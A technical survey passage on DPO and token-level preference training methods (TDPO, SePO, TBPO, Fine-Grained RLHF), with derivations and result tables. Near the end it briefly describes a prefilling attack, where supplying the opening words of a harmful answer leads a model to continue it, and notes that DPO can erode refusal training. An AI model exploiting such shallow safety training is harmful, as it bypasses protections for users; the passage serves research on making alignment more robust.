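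There is little evidence on whether DPO learns to credit the right tokens. *From r to Q* (2024) tested a DPO-trained Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on a summary containing a deliberately inserted wrong job title and salary. The model's token rewards singled out the inserted errors and stayed about level elsewhere, but this is one hand-picked example. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites such results as evidence that DPO can direct its signal to key tokens, and suggests using the token rewards in further training.

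*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion from another worked example, in which DPO's token rewards were imprecise. On held-out pairs, a modified loss, DPO-BMC, produced a larger average gap between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses than DPO did (0.74 against 0.54). This gap is measured over whole responses, so it doesn't show whether DPO-BMC assigns credit more accurately within them.

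### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the rewards. DPO reached a higher reward at every level of KL divergence than every other method tested, including a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

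For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared each method's output with summaries that people had written. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable token. DPO also lost less quality at higher temperatures. In a direct comparison with 272 respondents, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt asked for concise summaries, but only 47% with a simpler prompt, so DPO's lead was small.

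The dialogue experiment, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, had no usable PPO baseline. The researchers tried a PPO model published by a third party but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute, and DPO did about as well. They also did little tuning of $\beta$, so the results may understate what DPO could do. Later studies compared DPO and PPO under better conditions.

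### Why many pairs stay in the wrong order

DPO is usually described as training a model to give preferred responses higher probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the aligned models scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, both trained with DPO, scored 54% and 53% by mean log-probability. Both scored 42% by summed log-probability, partly because chosen responses tend to be longer and each extra token lowers the sum.

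Perfect optimisation would do far better. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, the ideal model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the toy example, if 90% of raters choose the Canberra answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last factor is $9^{10}$, and the ideal model makes that answer about 1.7 billion times as probable as the other. This formula gives median ranking accuracies of 97% to 99% for the two DPO models over a range of $\beta$ values.

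In practice, training stops long before this point. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they present in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

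The reason is the reference model. If it gives the rejected response a log-probability $c$ higher than the chosen one, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss falls below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the toy example, $c$ is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.659, so the trained model's loss of 0.630 is low enough. For long responses, $c$ can easily be 50, which lowers the threshold to 0.007. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones. RRHF's loss penalizes a wrong order directly, and RRHF raised Alpaca's ranking accuracy from 45% to 62%, though on a different model and test.

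DPO can improve a model's answers even when its ranking accuracy is low. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rises together with the win rate, the share of answers that a judge prefers, only early in training. Once the weights had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Reducing the influence of the reference model in the loss had a similar effect. They suspect that pushing the implicit rewards too far apart damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining, and they suggest using stronger reference models and repeating DPO on fresh samples. They trained on only one dataset, so the exact share of corrected rankings may differ on others.

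### When the chosen response becomes less probable

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. Suppose the log probability of "Canberra" drops from −1.2 to −2.2 and that of "Sydney" from −0.5 to −2.8. The log ratios are −1.0 and −2.3, a difference of 1.3, so the loss is again 0.630. But "Canberra" now has a probability of 11% and "Sydney" 6%, so the model produces some other word 83% of the time. Several groups observed this drop in both probabilities in practice, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

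Razin and colleagues ruled out limited model capacity, the SFT stage before DPO, and training on many examples at once as explanations for why the preferred response loses probability. They trained each model on a single prompt whose two responses were one token each. The preferred token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 in every setting. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". The preferred token also lost probability without an SFT stage.

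This happens because a network computes the scores of all words from one shared internal state. If it could adjust each score separately, DPO would raise the chosen word's score, lower the rejected word's and leave the rest alone, so the chosen word would always become more probable. In an invented example, the internal state is a single number $h$, and each word's score is $h$ times a fixed number: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". At $h = -1$, the probabilities are about 4%, 26% and 70%. The score of "No" minus that of "Never" equals $h$, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases $h$. At $h = 1$, "No" is nearly three times as probable as "Never", but its probability has fallen to 11%, and that of "Yes" has risen to 84%.

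In a real model, each word has a vector $W$ instead of a number. Razin and colleagues prove that, when each response is a single token, another token $z$ gains log-probability in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$, apart from a term that is the same for all tokens. When the chosen and rejected words are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining vector can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

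For longer responses, they add up the network's internal states over the tokens of each response, which gives $H_w$ for the chosen response and $H_l$ for the rejected one. Their similarity measure, the CHES score, is $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits between the two responses did not predict the fall on this data, although Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that pairs differing by only a few edits cause it.

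Likelihood displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, on pairs of the models' own responses. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and the loss lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. Displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has improved many models.

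### Fixes to the data and to the loss

One remedy is to choose the pairs more carefully. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% still worked, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding an SFT term on the chosen response also prevented refusal rates from dropping, but they rose less than with the 5% filter. Training on human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from many different models avoided the problem without filtering.

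Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar quality and the Qwen2 team paired only the best and worst of several responses. In their own translation and summarisation experiments, adding near-ties to the data made DPO's output worse, though it also kept the model closer to the reference model. The formula for the ideal policy suggests why. If raters are evenly split, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the last factor is 1, so the odds between the two responses should stay the same. The researchers also built versions of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome and train the difference in implicit reward between tied responses towards zero. These versions could use near-ties without the loss in quality, so developers need not discard judgements they have paid for.

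According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the rejected response dominates training because of the logarithm in the loss. Lowering a rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes its log-probability by 0.69, as much as raising a chosen response's probability from 0.30 to 0.60. In the toy example, the log-probability of "Canberra" starts at −1.2 and can rise by at most 1.2, because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, while that of "Sydney" can fall without limit. Pal and colleagues' fix, DPOP, penalises the model when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model, but *Rethinking DPO* argues that it has the same weakness. *DPO-Shift* (2025) instead modifies the rejected response's reward with a function whose values lie between 0 and 1, to reduce the conflict between two similar responses.

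Other methods replace the single weight per pair. TDPO and SePO do so with ordinary preference pairs, and *Se-DPO* (2026) learns a separate credit for each token during training. In one test, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were still there at the end. A method that fixes the important tokens at the start would have missed most of those that mattered later, at least by the model's own measure.

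## TDPO and SePO: token-level losses trained on ordinary response pairs

Token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO) and selective preference optimisation (SePO) train on the same preference pairs as DPO, with no labels for individual words or sentences. TDPO adds a separate constraint at every position in a response, while SePO drops most tokens from the loss. Only the loss is finer-grained than DPO's, so any benefit must come from how it spreads one judgement over many tokens.

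### TDPO: a restraint at every position

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that, on a film-review task, DPO moved the model away from the reference model much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. DPO's derivation limits the divergence only for whole responses, so they redid the derivation token by token.

They treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The value $V(s)$ is the total reward to expect if the reference model continues from there. $Q(s,z)$ is the same expectation if the next token is $z$ and the reference model continues after that. The advantage $A(s,z)$ is the difference, $Q(s,z) - V(s)$. At every state, TDPO looks for the next-token distribution with the highest average advantage, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the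 reference model. The same reasoning as in DPO gives

$$Q(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

In DPO, $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two responses. Here it depends on everything written so far, and two responses soon differ in that. Zeng and colleagues solve this by using the advantage instead of $Q$. Averaging the formula over the reference model's next tokens gives $V(s)$, which contains the same $\log Z(s)$, and subtracting removes it:

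$$A(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

They then assume that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. The sum of the advantages differs from the sum of the rewards only by the value of the prompt, which both responses share, so the Bradley–Terry model works just as well with advantages. With $\Delta(y)$ as the log ratio from DPO and $K(y)$ as the sum of the KL terms over all positions in $y$, the loss of the first version is

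$$L_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] - \beta[K(y_l) - K(y_w)]\big)$$

The divergence in $K$ is the forward KL, averaged over the reference model's distribution, whereas the penalty in the RLHF objective is the reverse KL, averaged over the trained model's distribution. The two differ when a model abandons an answer it used to give. Suppose training lowered the probability of "Sydney" from 61% to 0.1% and raised that of "Canberra" from 30% to 90%. The reverse KL at that position would be about 1.0 and the forward KL about 3.6, because the forward KL gives more weight to the loss of a word to which the reference model gave a high probability. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low diversity of DPO's output to the reverse KL and hoped that the forward KL would preserve more of it.

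The first version has an odd side effect. Its loss falls when $K(y_w)$ grows, so training has a reason to move the model away from the reference model on the chosen response. Zeng and colleagues explain that this widens the gap between the chosen token and the average token, which speeds up training, but they preferred stability. In the second version, the code treats $K(y_w)$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, an operation called stop-gradient (sg):

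$$L_{\text{TDPO}_2} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] - \alpha\beta[K(y_l) - \text{sg}(K(y_w))]\big)$$

The new parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the restraint. Gradients flow through the divergence on the rejected response, so training holds it down, while the divergence on the chosen response serves only as a reference level.

Little of this depends on the preference label, as the toy pair shows. After the shift in the DPO example, the model has "Canberra" at −0.6 and "Sydney" at −1.2, and the forward KL at the fourth position is about 0.20. Both answers have the same text before that position, so the same 0.20 appears in $K(y_w)$ and $K(y_l)$ and cancels. If the model's predictions for the full stops haven't changed, both versions of TDPO have the same loss as DPO, 0.630. The gradients differ because the second version passes a gradient only through the 0.20 in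 $K(y_l)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that gradient cancels about 12% of DPO's push on the raw score for "Canberra" and about 15% of its push on the raw score for "Sydney".

TDPO still applies one weight per pair to the preference term, since every token's log ratio enters the loss with the same factor. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model works token by token. Its target at each position is the reference model's distribution over the next token, which does not show which words in the response were good.

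### What TDPO's experiments measured

On film reviews, with a set-up like the original DPO experiments, both versions of TDPO reached higher rewards than DPO at the same divergence from the reference model, and the second version did better than the first. Values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 made the reward harder to optimise, so Zeng and colleagues used 0.5 for the remaining experiments.

The most quoted results come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The researchers ran SFT on Pythia-2.8B with the chosen responses and used the result as the reference model. They also tested f-DPO, an earlier variant that replaces the divergence in DPO's derivation, here with the forward KL.

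| Method | "Accuracy" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO, second version | 67.33% | 4.915 |

Entropy, estimated from 25 samples per prompt, measures how varied the responses are. Zeng and colleagues describe the accuracy column as the accuracy of generated responses relative to the chosen completions, but open-ended answers to a request for advice can't be accurate in that sense. The column most likely reports the figure that DPO training code usually records, the share of held-out pairs in which the model's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. If so, guessing would give 50%, and the 67.33% doesn't directly measure the quality of the model's text. Chen and colleagues' results on ranking accuracy are a reason to be cautious with this kind of number.

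Every method that uses the forward KL had higher diversity than DPO, including f-DPO, which had the lowest accuracy of the four methods. Accuracy rose by 0.65 points from DPO to the first version of TDPO, and by another 7.25 points to the second version, which adds a stop-gradient and uses a smaller coefficient. The paper's token-level derivation leads to the first version, so most of the accuracy gain came from a later adjustment made for stability.

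The comparisons of actual responses are less striking. When GPT-4 compared responses sampled at a temperature of 0.75 with the dataset's chosen responses, DPO and both versions of TDPO won at least half of the time. On MT-Bench, the second version of TDPO had a higher win rate than SFT, PPO, DPO and the first version. The PPO baseline used a third party's published reward model.

### RTO and SePO: reading token rewards from a DPO-trained model

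Other researchers used DPO as a measuring instrument. If a model trained with DPO gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, the preference data presumably favoured that token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, give the theory behind this. For an ideally trained policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

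Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for token $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $V^*$ is the best future reward obtainable from a state, net of the KL penalty. When the log ratios are summed over a response, the intermediate $V^*$ terms cancel and only the prompt's remains. The sum is therefore right for each response, apart from this constant, which both responses share.

In the toy example, suppose the whole reward arrives with the full stop, +1 after "Canberra" and −1 after "Sydney", with $\beta = 1$. $V^*$ is 0.07 before the deciding word and 1 after "Canberra", so "Canberra" has a log ratio of 0.93. "Sydney" has a log ratio of −1.07. The full stop after "Canberra" has a log ratio of 1 − 1 = 0. The credit therefore falls on the word that changes $V^*$, which is where a reader would put it.

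Reinforced token optimisation (RTO), from *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), trains with PPO and uses the log ratio of a DPO-style policy as the reward for each token, instead of giving one score at the end of the response. A second term, with its own coefficient, accounts for how far the current policy has moved. RTO needs no separate network for its token rewards, but it requires the PPO training that DPO avoids. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, traces the idea of turning preferences between whole texts into token-level guidance back to earlier work by Yang and others.

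SePO uses the scores only to decide which tokens to train on. It works in four steps:

1. Run SFT on a small pretrained model with the chosen responses, to get a base model.
2. Train a copy of the base model with DPO on the preference pairs. Yang, Liu and colleagues call the result the oracle.
3. Score every token in the dataset by its log-probability under the oracle minus its log-probability under the base model. Keep the k% with the highest scores in each chosen response and the k% with the lowest scores in each rejected one.
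4. Train the larger target model on the selected tokens alone, with the loss

$$L_{\text{SePO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\gamma\, m(y_w) - \gamma\, m(y_l)\big)$$

where $m(y)$ is the target model's mean log-probability over the selected tokens of $y$ and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. The loss has no reference model. It is close to RRHF's ranking term, but it has a smooth logistic shape instead of a hinge and leaves most tokens out.

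If the oracle changed in the same way as the DPO model in the toy example, it would score "Canberra" at +0.6, "Sydney" at −0.7 and the other tokens at zero. With k at 20%, SePO correctly selects these two tokens, one from each answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss starts at $\log(1 + e^{0.7})$, or 1.10, and training raises the probability of "Canberra" and lowers that of "Sydney". SePO leaves out the full stops, which DPO also trains on. All selected tokens count equally, so a token's score only determines whether it is selected.

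### How much SePO gains, and from what

The main experiments kept 30% of the tokens. The oracles, TinyLLaMA with 1.1 billion parameters and Pythia with 1 billion, learned from the 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback, and SePO then trained five models with up to 13 billion parameters. The baselines included RRHF and SimPO. SimPO, from 2024, compares mean log-probabilities, requires a margin between them and uses no reference model. The table gives the share of Arena-Hard questions on which a GPT-4o judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's.

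| Model | Before | DPO | RRHF | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.34% | 5.71% | 4.37% | 5.20% | 6.30% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4.23% | 10.20% | 7.47% | 8.00% | 10.94% |
| TinyLLaMA-Chat 1.1B | 1.60% | 2.20% | 3.10% | 2.61% | 4.10% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 4.60% | 8.50% | 9.40% | 9.59% | 10.30% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 12.00% | 13.48% | 13.84% | 14.70% | 15.50% |

SePO has the best score in every row, but its lead over the next best method is between three and five of Arena-Hard's 500 questions. At a win rate of 10%, the standard error is about seven questions. Five leads in the same direction are better evidence than one, but they are not five independent tests, because the models answered the same questions and learned from the same data.

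Yang, Liu and colleagues discuss TDPO and RTO as earlier token-level methods but don't include either as a baseline. They compare SePO only with methods whose preference signal covers whole responses, so the experiments don't show whether SePO spreads one label over the tokens better than TDPO and RTO, the methods most similar to it.

Their test of different selection rates shows more about where the gain comes from. They varied the share of tokens kept and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 requests whose scoring corrects for judges' preference for long answers. For LLaMA2-Chat 7B, the win rate rose from 8.37% with a tenth of the tokens to 14.8% with half of them, then stayed at around 14.7% as the share grew. This supports the idea that the other half adds little. But SimPO, which trains on all tokens, reached 13.58% on the same test. SePO's loss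 beat that by about a point even when it kept nearly all tokens, so leaving tokens out can't be the main reason for its lead on this model. Other differences between the two losses, such as SimPO's margin, are more likely reasons.

The rejected responses are a partial exception. For TinyLLaMA, raising the share of rejected tokens from 10% to 90% made the model worse in four of the five settings for chosen tokens, and the larger models followed a similar pattern. Lowering the probability of ordinary words because they appear in a bad answer seems to do more harm than raising the probability of ordinary words in a good one. This fits the finding from work on DPO that the rejected response tends to dominate training.

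Selection only works if the oracle is good:

- When the TinyLLaMA oracle learned from less than 40% of the preference data, TinyLLaMA-Chat ended up worse than before training. The threshold was 50% for LLaMA2-Chat 7B and 70% for the 13B model.
- A Pythia oracle with 410 million parameters brought the 6.9B model to 13% on AlpacaEval 2.0, slightly above DPO's 12.78%. A 1.4B oracle was 1.84 points better than that.
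- With a 70M oracle, the same model reached only about 5.7%, and it had scored 5.0% before training. The smallest oracles gave most tokens similar scores, so they could hardly tell the important ones apart.

The main comparison does not include a model trained on a random 30% of the tokens, which would have been the simplest control. The differences between oracles partly make up for this, because a bad oracle should have done about as well as a good one if the choice of tokens made no difference.

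SePO also did better with poor data. When the researchers trained LLaMA2-Chat 13B on the older Helpful and Harmless pairs, SePO raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 13.63%, while DPO lowered it to 10.63%. IPO, RRHF and SimPO lowered it too. SePO may do less damage to an already good model because it trains on fewer tokens.

On MT-Bench, SePO had the best score in 70% of the comparisons on writing, role-play, extraction and general questions, but in only 40% of those on maths and coding. Yang, Liu and colleagues suspect that a model learns a chain of reasoning badly when most of its steps are missing. They also note that their oracle and target models had to share a vocabulary, so an oracle from one model family can't easily select tokens for another. In the conference version, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim that SePO saves up to 60% of GPU training hours.

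### Selecting and weighting tokens by other signals

Training an oracle takes time, and several later methods do without one. *ConfPO* (2025) takes SimPO's loss and computes the mean log-probability over selected tokens only, as SePO does. *ConfPO* selects tokens by the model's confidence, the probability the model gives each token during training, which has to be computed anyway. It reports consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard over methods that treat all tokens alike, with no additional computation. Because the selection follows the model as it changes, it also avoids a weakness of SePO, which chooses its tokens once before training and so misses the kind of shift found in the Se-DPO test. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) also selects tokens, using sparse masks to control training.

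*T-REG* (2025) gets token rewards from the model itself, using pairs of opposite prompts, and uses them as weak guidance for spreading the response-level reward over the tokens. The reported gains over the baselines are up to 3.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4% on Arena-Hard. These token rewards do add information that the preference pairs don't contain.

Token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO) changes the model of preference. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that TDPO and TIS-DPO, a related method that weights tokens by importance sampling, are less token-level than they look, because both start from a Bradley–Terry model of whole responses and only redistribute its signal over the positions. TBPO instead assumes a Bradley–Terry comparison at every position, where the next token of the chosen response should be preferred to the next token of the rejected one,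 given the two texts so far.

Such a comparison is awkward because the two tokens follow different texts. If the chosen response was already better by its tenth word, the eleventh word shouldn't get credit for that. TBPO multiplies each comparison by a correction that depends only on the two preceding texts. The TBPO-Q variant learns this correction with a small additional network, while TBPO-A estimates it from the KL divergence between the reference model and the model in training. The loss comes from a family of distance measures called Bregman divergences, which includes DPO's logistic loss as a special case.

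The comparisons run position by position up to the length of the shorter response, so they can pair unrelated tokens and leave out important ones. If the chosen answer were "Sure, the capital is Canberra." and the rejected one "The capital is Sydney.", the loss would compare "Sure" with "The", the comma with "capital", and so on for five positions. It would compare "capital" with "Sydney" and leave out "Canberra", which is at position six. Such mismatches may average out in long responses and over many pairs. Nguyen and colleagues present the token-level comparisons as an approximation that helps the model build good partial answers, and they don't claim that better individual token choices always make a better text.

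### Re-running TDPO

TBPO's experiments are also the closest thing to an independent test of TDPO, because Nguyen and colleagues ran the older methods as baselines. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback and averaged the scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. BPO applies the same kind of loss as TBPO to whole responses.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
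|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

TDPO did worse than DPO on Mistral and better on the other model. Most of the gap on Mistral came from the school maths problems of GSM8K, where TDPO solved 28.65% and DPO 34.87%, with standard errors of about 1.2 points. These tests check whether preference training damages general abilities, so they don't settle which method follows people's preferences better. On MT-Bench, Nguyen and colleagues describe TDPO as the strongest of the older methods, and many of its comparisons with TBPO ended in a tie.

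The diversity result replicated less well. On 100 held-out prompts, TDPO's responses were about as diverse as those of DPO and BPO, with lower entropy and more overlap between samples than TBPO's. TDPO therefore showed almost none of the diversity advantage that Zeng and colleagues designed it to have. The models, data and SFT checkpoints all differed from theirs, and 100 prompts is a small sample, so the original finding may still hold for Pythia on the Helpful and Harmless data.

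BPO and TBPO use the same family of losses and the same pairs, so the gap between them is the fairest measure here of what the finer loss contributes. With the better TBPO variant for each model, the gap is 2.7 points on Mistral and 4.8 on Llama 3. The true gap may be smaller, because Nguyen and colleagues developed TBPO and baselines often get less tuning than new methods. TBPO also did well on maths, scoring 39.34% on GSM8K with Mistral, while SePO's results were weakest there. This may be because SePO leaves out most tokens of a solution, while TBPO trains on nearly all of them.

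### Do only a few tokens matter?

SePO's premise is that a small share of the tokens accounts for most of the preference. To support it, Yang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 assign a reward to every token in 1,000 samples from each of two datasets. In the chosen responses of the instruction-following set, the top 35.6% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total reward. In the question-answering set, about half of the tokens accounted for a little over 80%. The rewards are only moderately concentrated, and they come from GPT-4 rather than human annotators.

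To study what alignment changes, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took responses written by Llama 2's chat model and checked how the pretrained model ranked the token at each position. The chat model's token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens on which the two models disagreed were mostly stylistic, such as those in greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers. The chat model was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison shows their combined effect.

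This supports selecting tokens, because alignment changes few of them and a method that finds those can ignore the rest. But SePO picks the tokens whose probability DPO changed most in the small oracle, and if those mainly affect style, then SePO mainly trains style. Its gains on writing and role-play and its weaker results on maths would fit this explanation, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

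This concentration can be a defect for safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changes a model mostly in the first few tokens of its response. A model that opens with a refusal usually keeps refusing, but if an attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer, the model often continues it. To fix this, they trained models to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which spreads the change over later tokens. Selecting the tokens that preference training already changes most would probably favour the opening words again and leave this weakness in place.

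Tokens that are important for one purpose may therefore be unimportant for another. The top 30% of tokens may differ depending on whether they are ranked by DPO's log ratio, GPT-4's judgement or the model's own confidence, and the results so far don't show how much these sets overlap.

### Whether an inferred token reward adds anything

One objection to all of these methods is that they compute token scores from pair labels and a pretrained network, so the scores can't contain more information about what people prefer than those two sources do. As far as information goes, this is correct. A person who chose the Canberra answer gave no opinion on the word "is", and no calculation can recover one. Similarly, the log ratio and the underlying token reward in SePO's formula divide the same total differently, and comparing whole responses can't distinguish them.

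A learner needs assumptions as well as information, so a better assumption can improve a model without any new labels, just as a better statistical model can give a better estimate from the same survey. DPO assumes that every token of a response should get the same weight, which is plainly false for most texts. The log ratio instead assumes that credit belongs to the tokens that change how likely the text is to be preferred, and the toy example shows why that is sensible. It also pools evidence across pairs, so an oracle trained on thousands of comparisons in which responses with wrong facts lose can learn to lower the probability of those facts.

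How well this works depends on how close DPO training comes to the ideal policy that the formula assumes. Chen and colleagues found that it stops well short, so the log ratios of a DPO-trained model only roughly estimate the ideal ones. When SePO used weak oracles, the estimates were so rough that training on the wrong tokens made the target model worse than no training at all.

The reply seems right in principle, but the evidence only partly confirms it. Weak oracles did worse than strong ones, so the inferred scores must contain some useful information, and TBPO's lead over BPO suggests that a finer loss can help when the labels stay the same. However, SePO keeps its lead on LLaMA2-Chat 7B even when it does almost no token selection, and TDPO's advantages shrank or reversed when other researchers ran it. A direct check would compare the inferred scores with labels on individual words. Yang,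 Liu and colleagues had GPT-4's token scores for part of their data, but they judged each oracle by the win rates of the models trained with it.

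## Fine-grained human feedback: judgements on sentences and spans

TDPO and SePO spread one judgement on a whole response over its tokens. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to mark the faulty passages in a model's answers, then trained the model on these marks with PPO. They call this method Fine-Grained RLHF. These finer labels contain information that a preference pair lacks.

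### Rewards inside the response

The annotators looked for three types of error, and each type has its own unit of text.

| Type of error | Unit of text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | sentence | +1 or −1 |
| Missing information | whole answer | one score |

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type. The relevance and fact models classify every unit as faulty or not. The completeness model learns from pairs of answers, like an ordinary reward model. During PPO, the reward for token $a_t$ is

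$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $k$ indexes the reward models and $j$ indexes the units of text that each one scores. $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in unit $j$, $w_k$ is the weight of reward model $k$, and the last term is the usual KL penalty.

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with "The capital is Sydney. Kangaroos live in Australia." Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The first full stop gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, because the sentence is relevant but false. The second gets −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, because the sentence is true but irrelevant, plus 0.3 times the completeness score. The penalty for "Sydney" comes at the end of its own sentence instead of the end of the answer, so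 fewer tokens could have caused it.

An experiment on toxic text tests the timing of rewards separately, without span labels. GPT-2-large continued prompts from the web, and Perspective, a toxicity classifier, scored the results from 0 to 1. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. These sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so both versions favour the same texts. The most toxic of four samples scored on average 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text, with a perplexity of 9.77 against 11.75. Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately and ended up with different KL penalties, which may explain part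 of the gap.

### The question-answering experiment

The main experiment used ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, with Wikipedia passages containing the information needed to answer them. Wu and colleagues split it into 3,853 training, 500 development and 948 test questions. They ran SFT on T5-large, an older Google language model, using 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered the other 2,853 training questions and the development questions, and annotators marked the errors in one answer to each. For the baseline, the same group of workers compared four answers to each question in all six pairs, and Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on these preferences. They then trained both the fine-grained version and the baseline with PPO.

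The table gives the scores of the fine-grained reward models on the test questions.

| Training | Parts of sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| SFT on all human answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
| Preference-based RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

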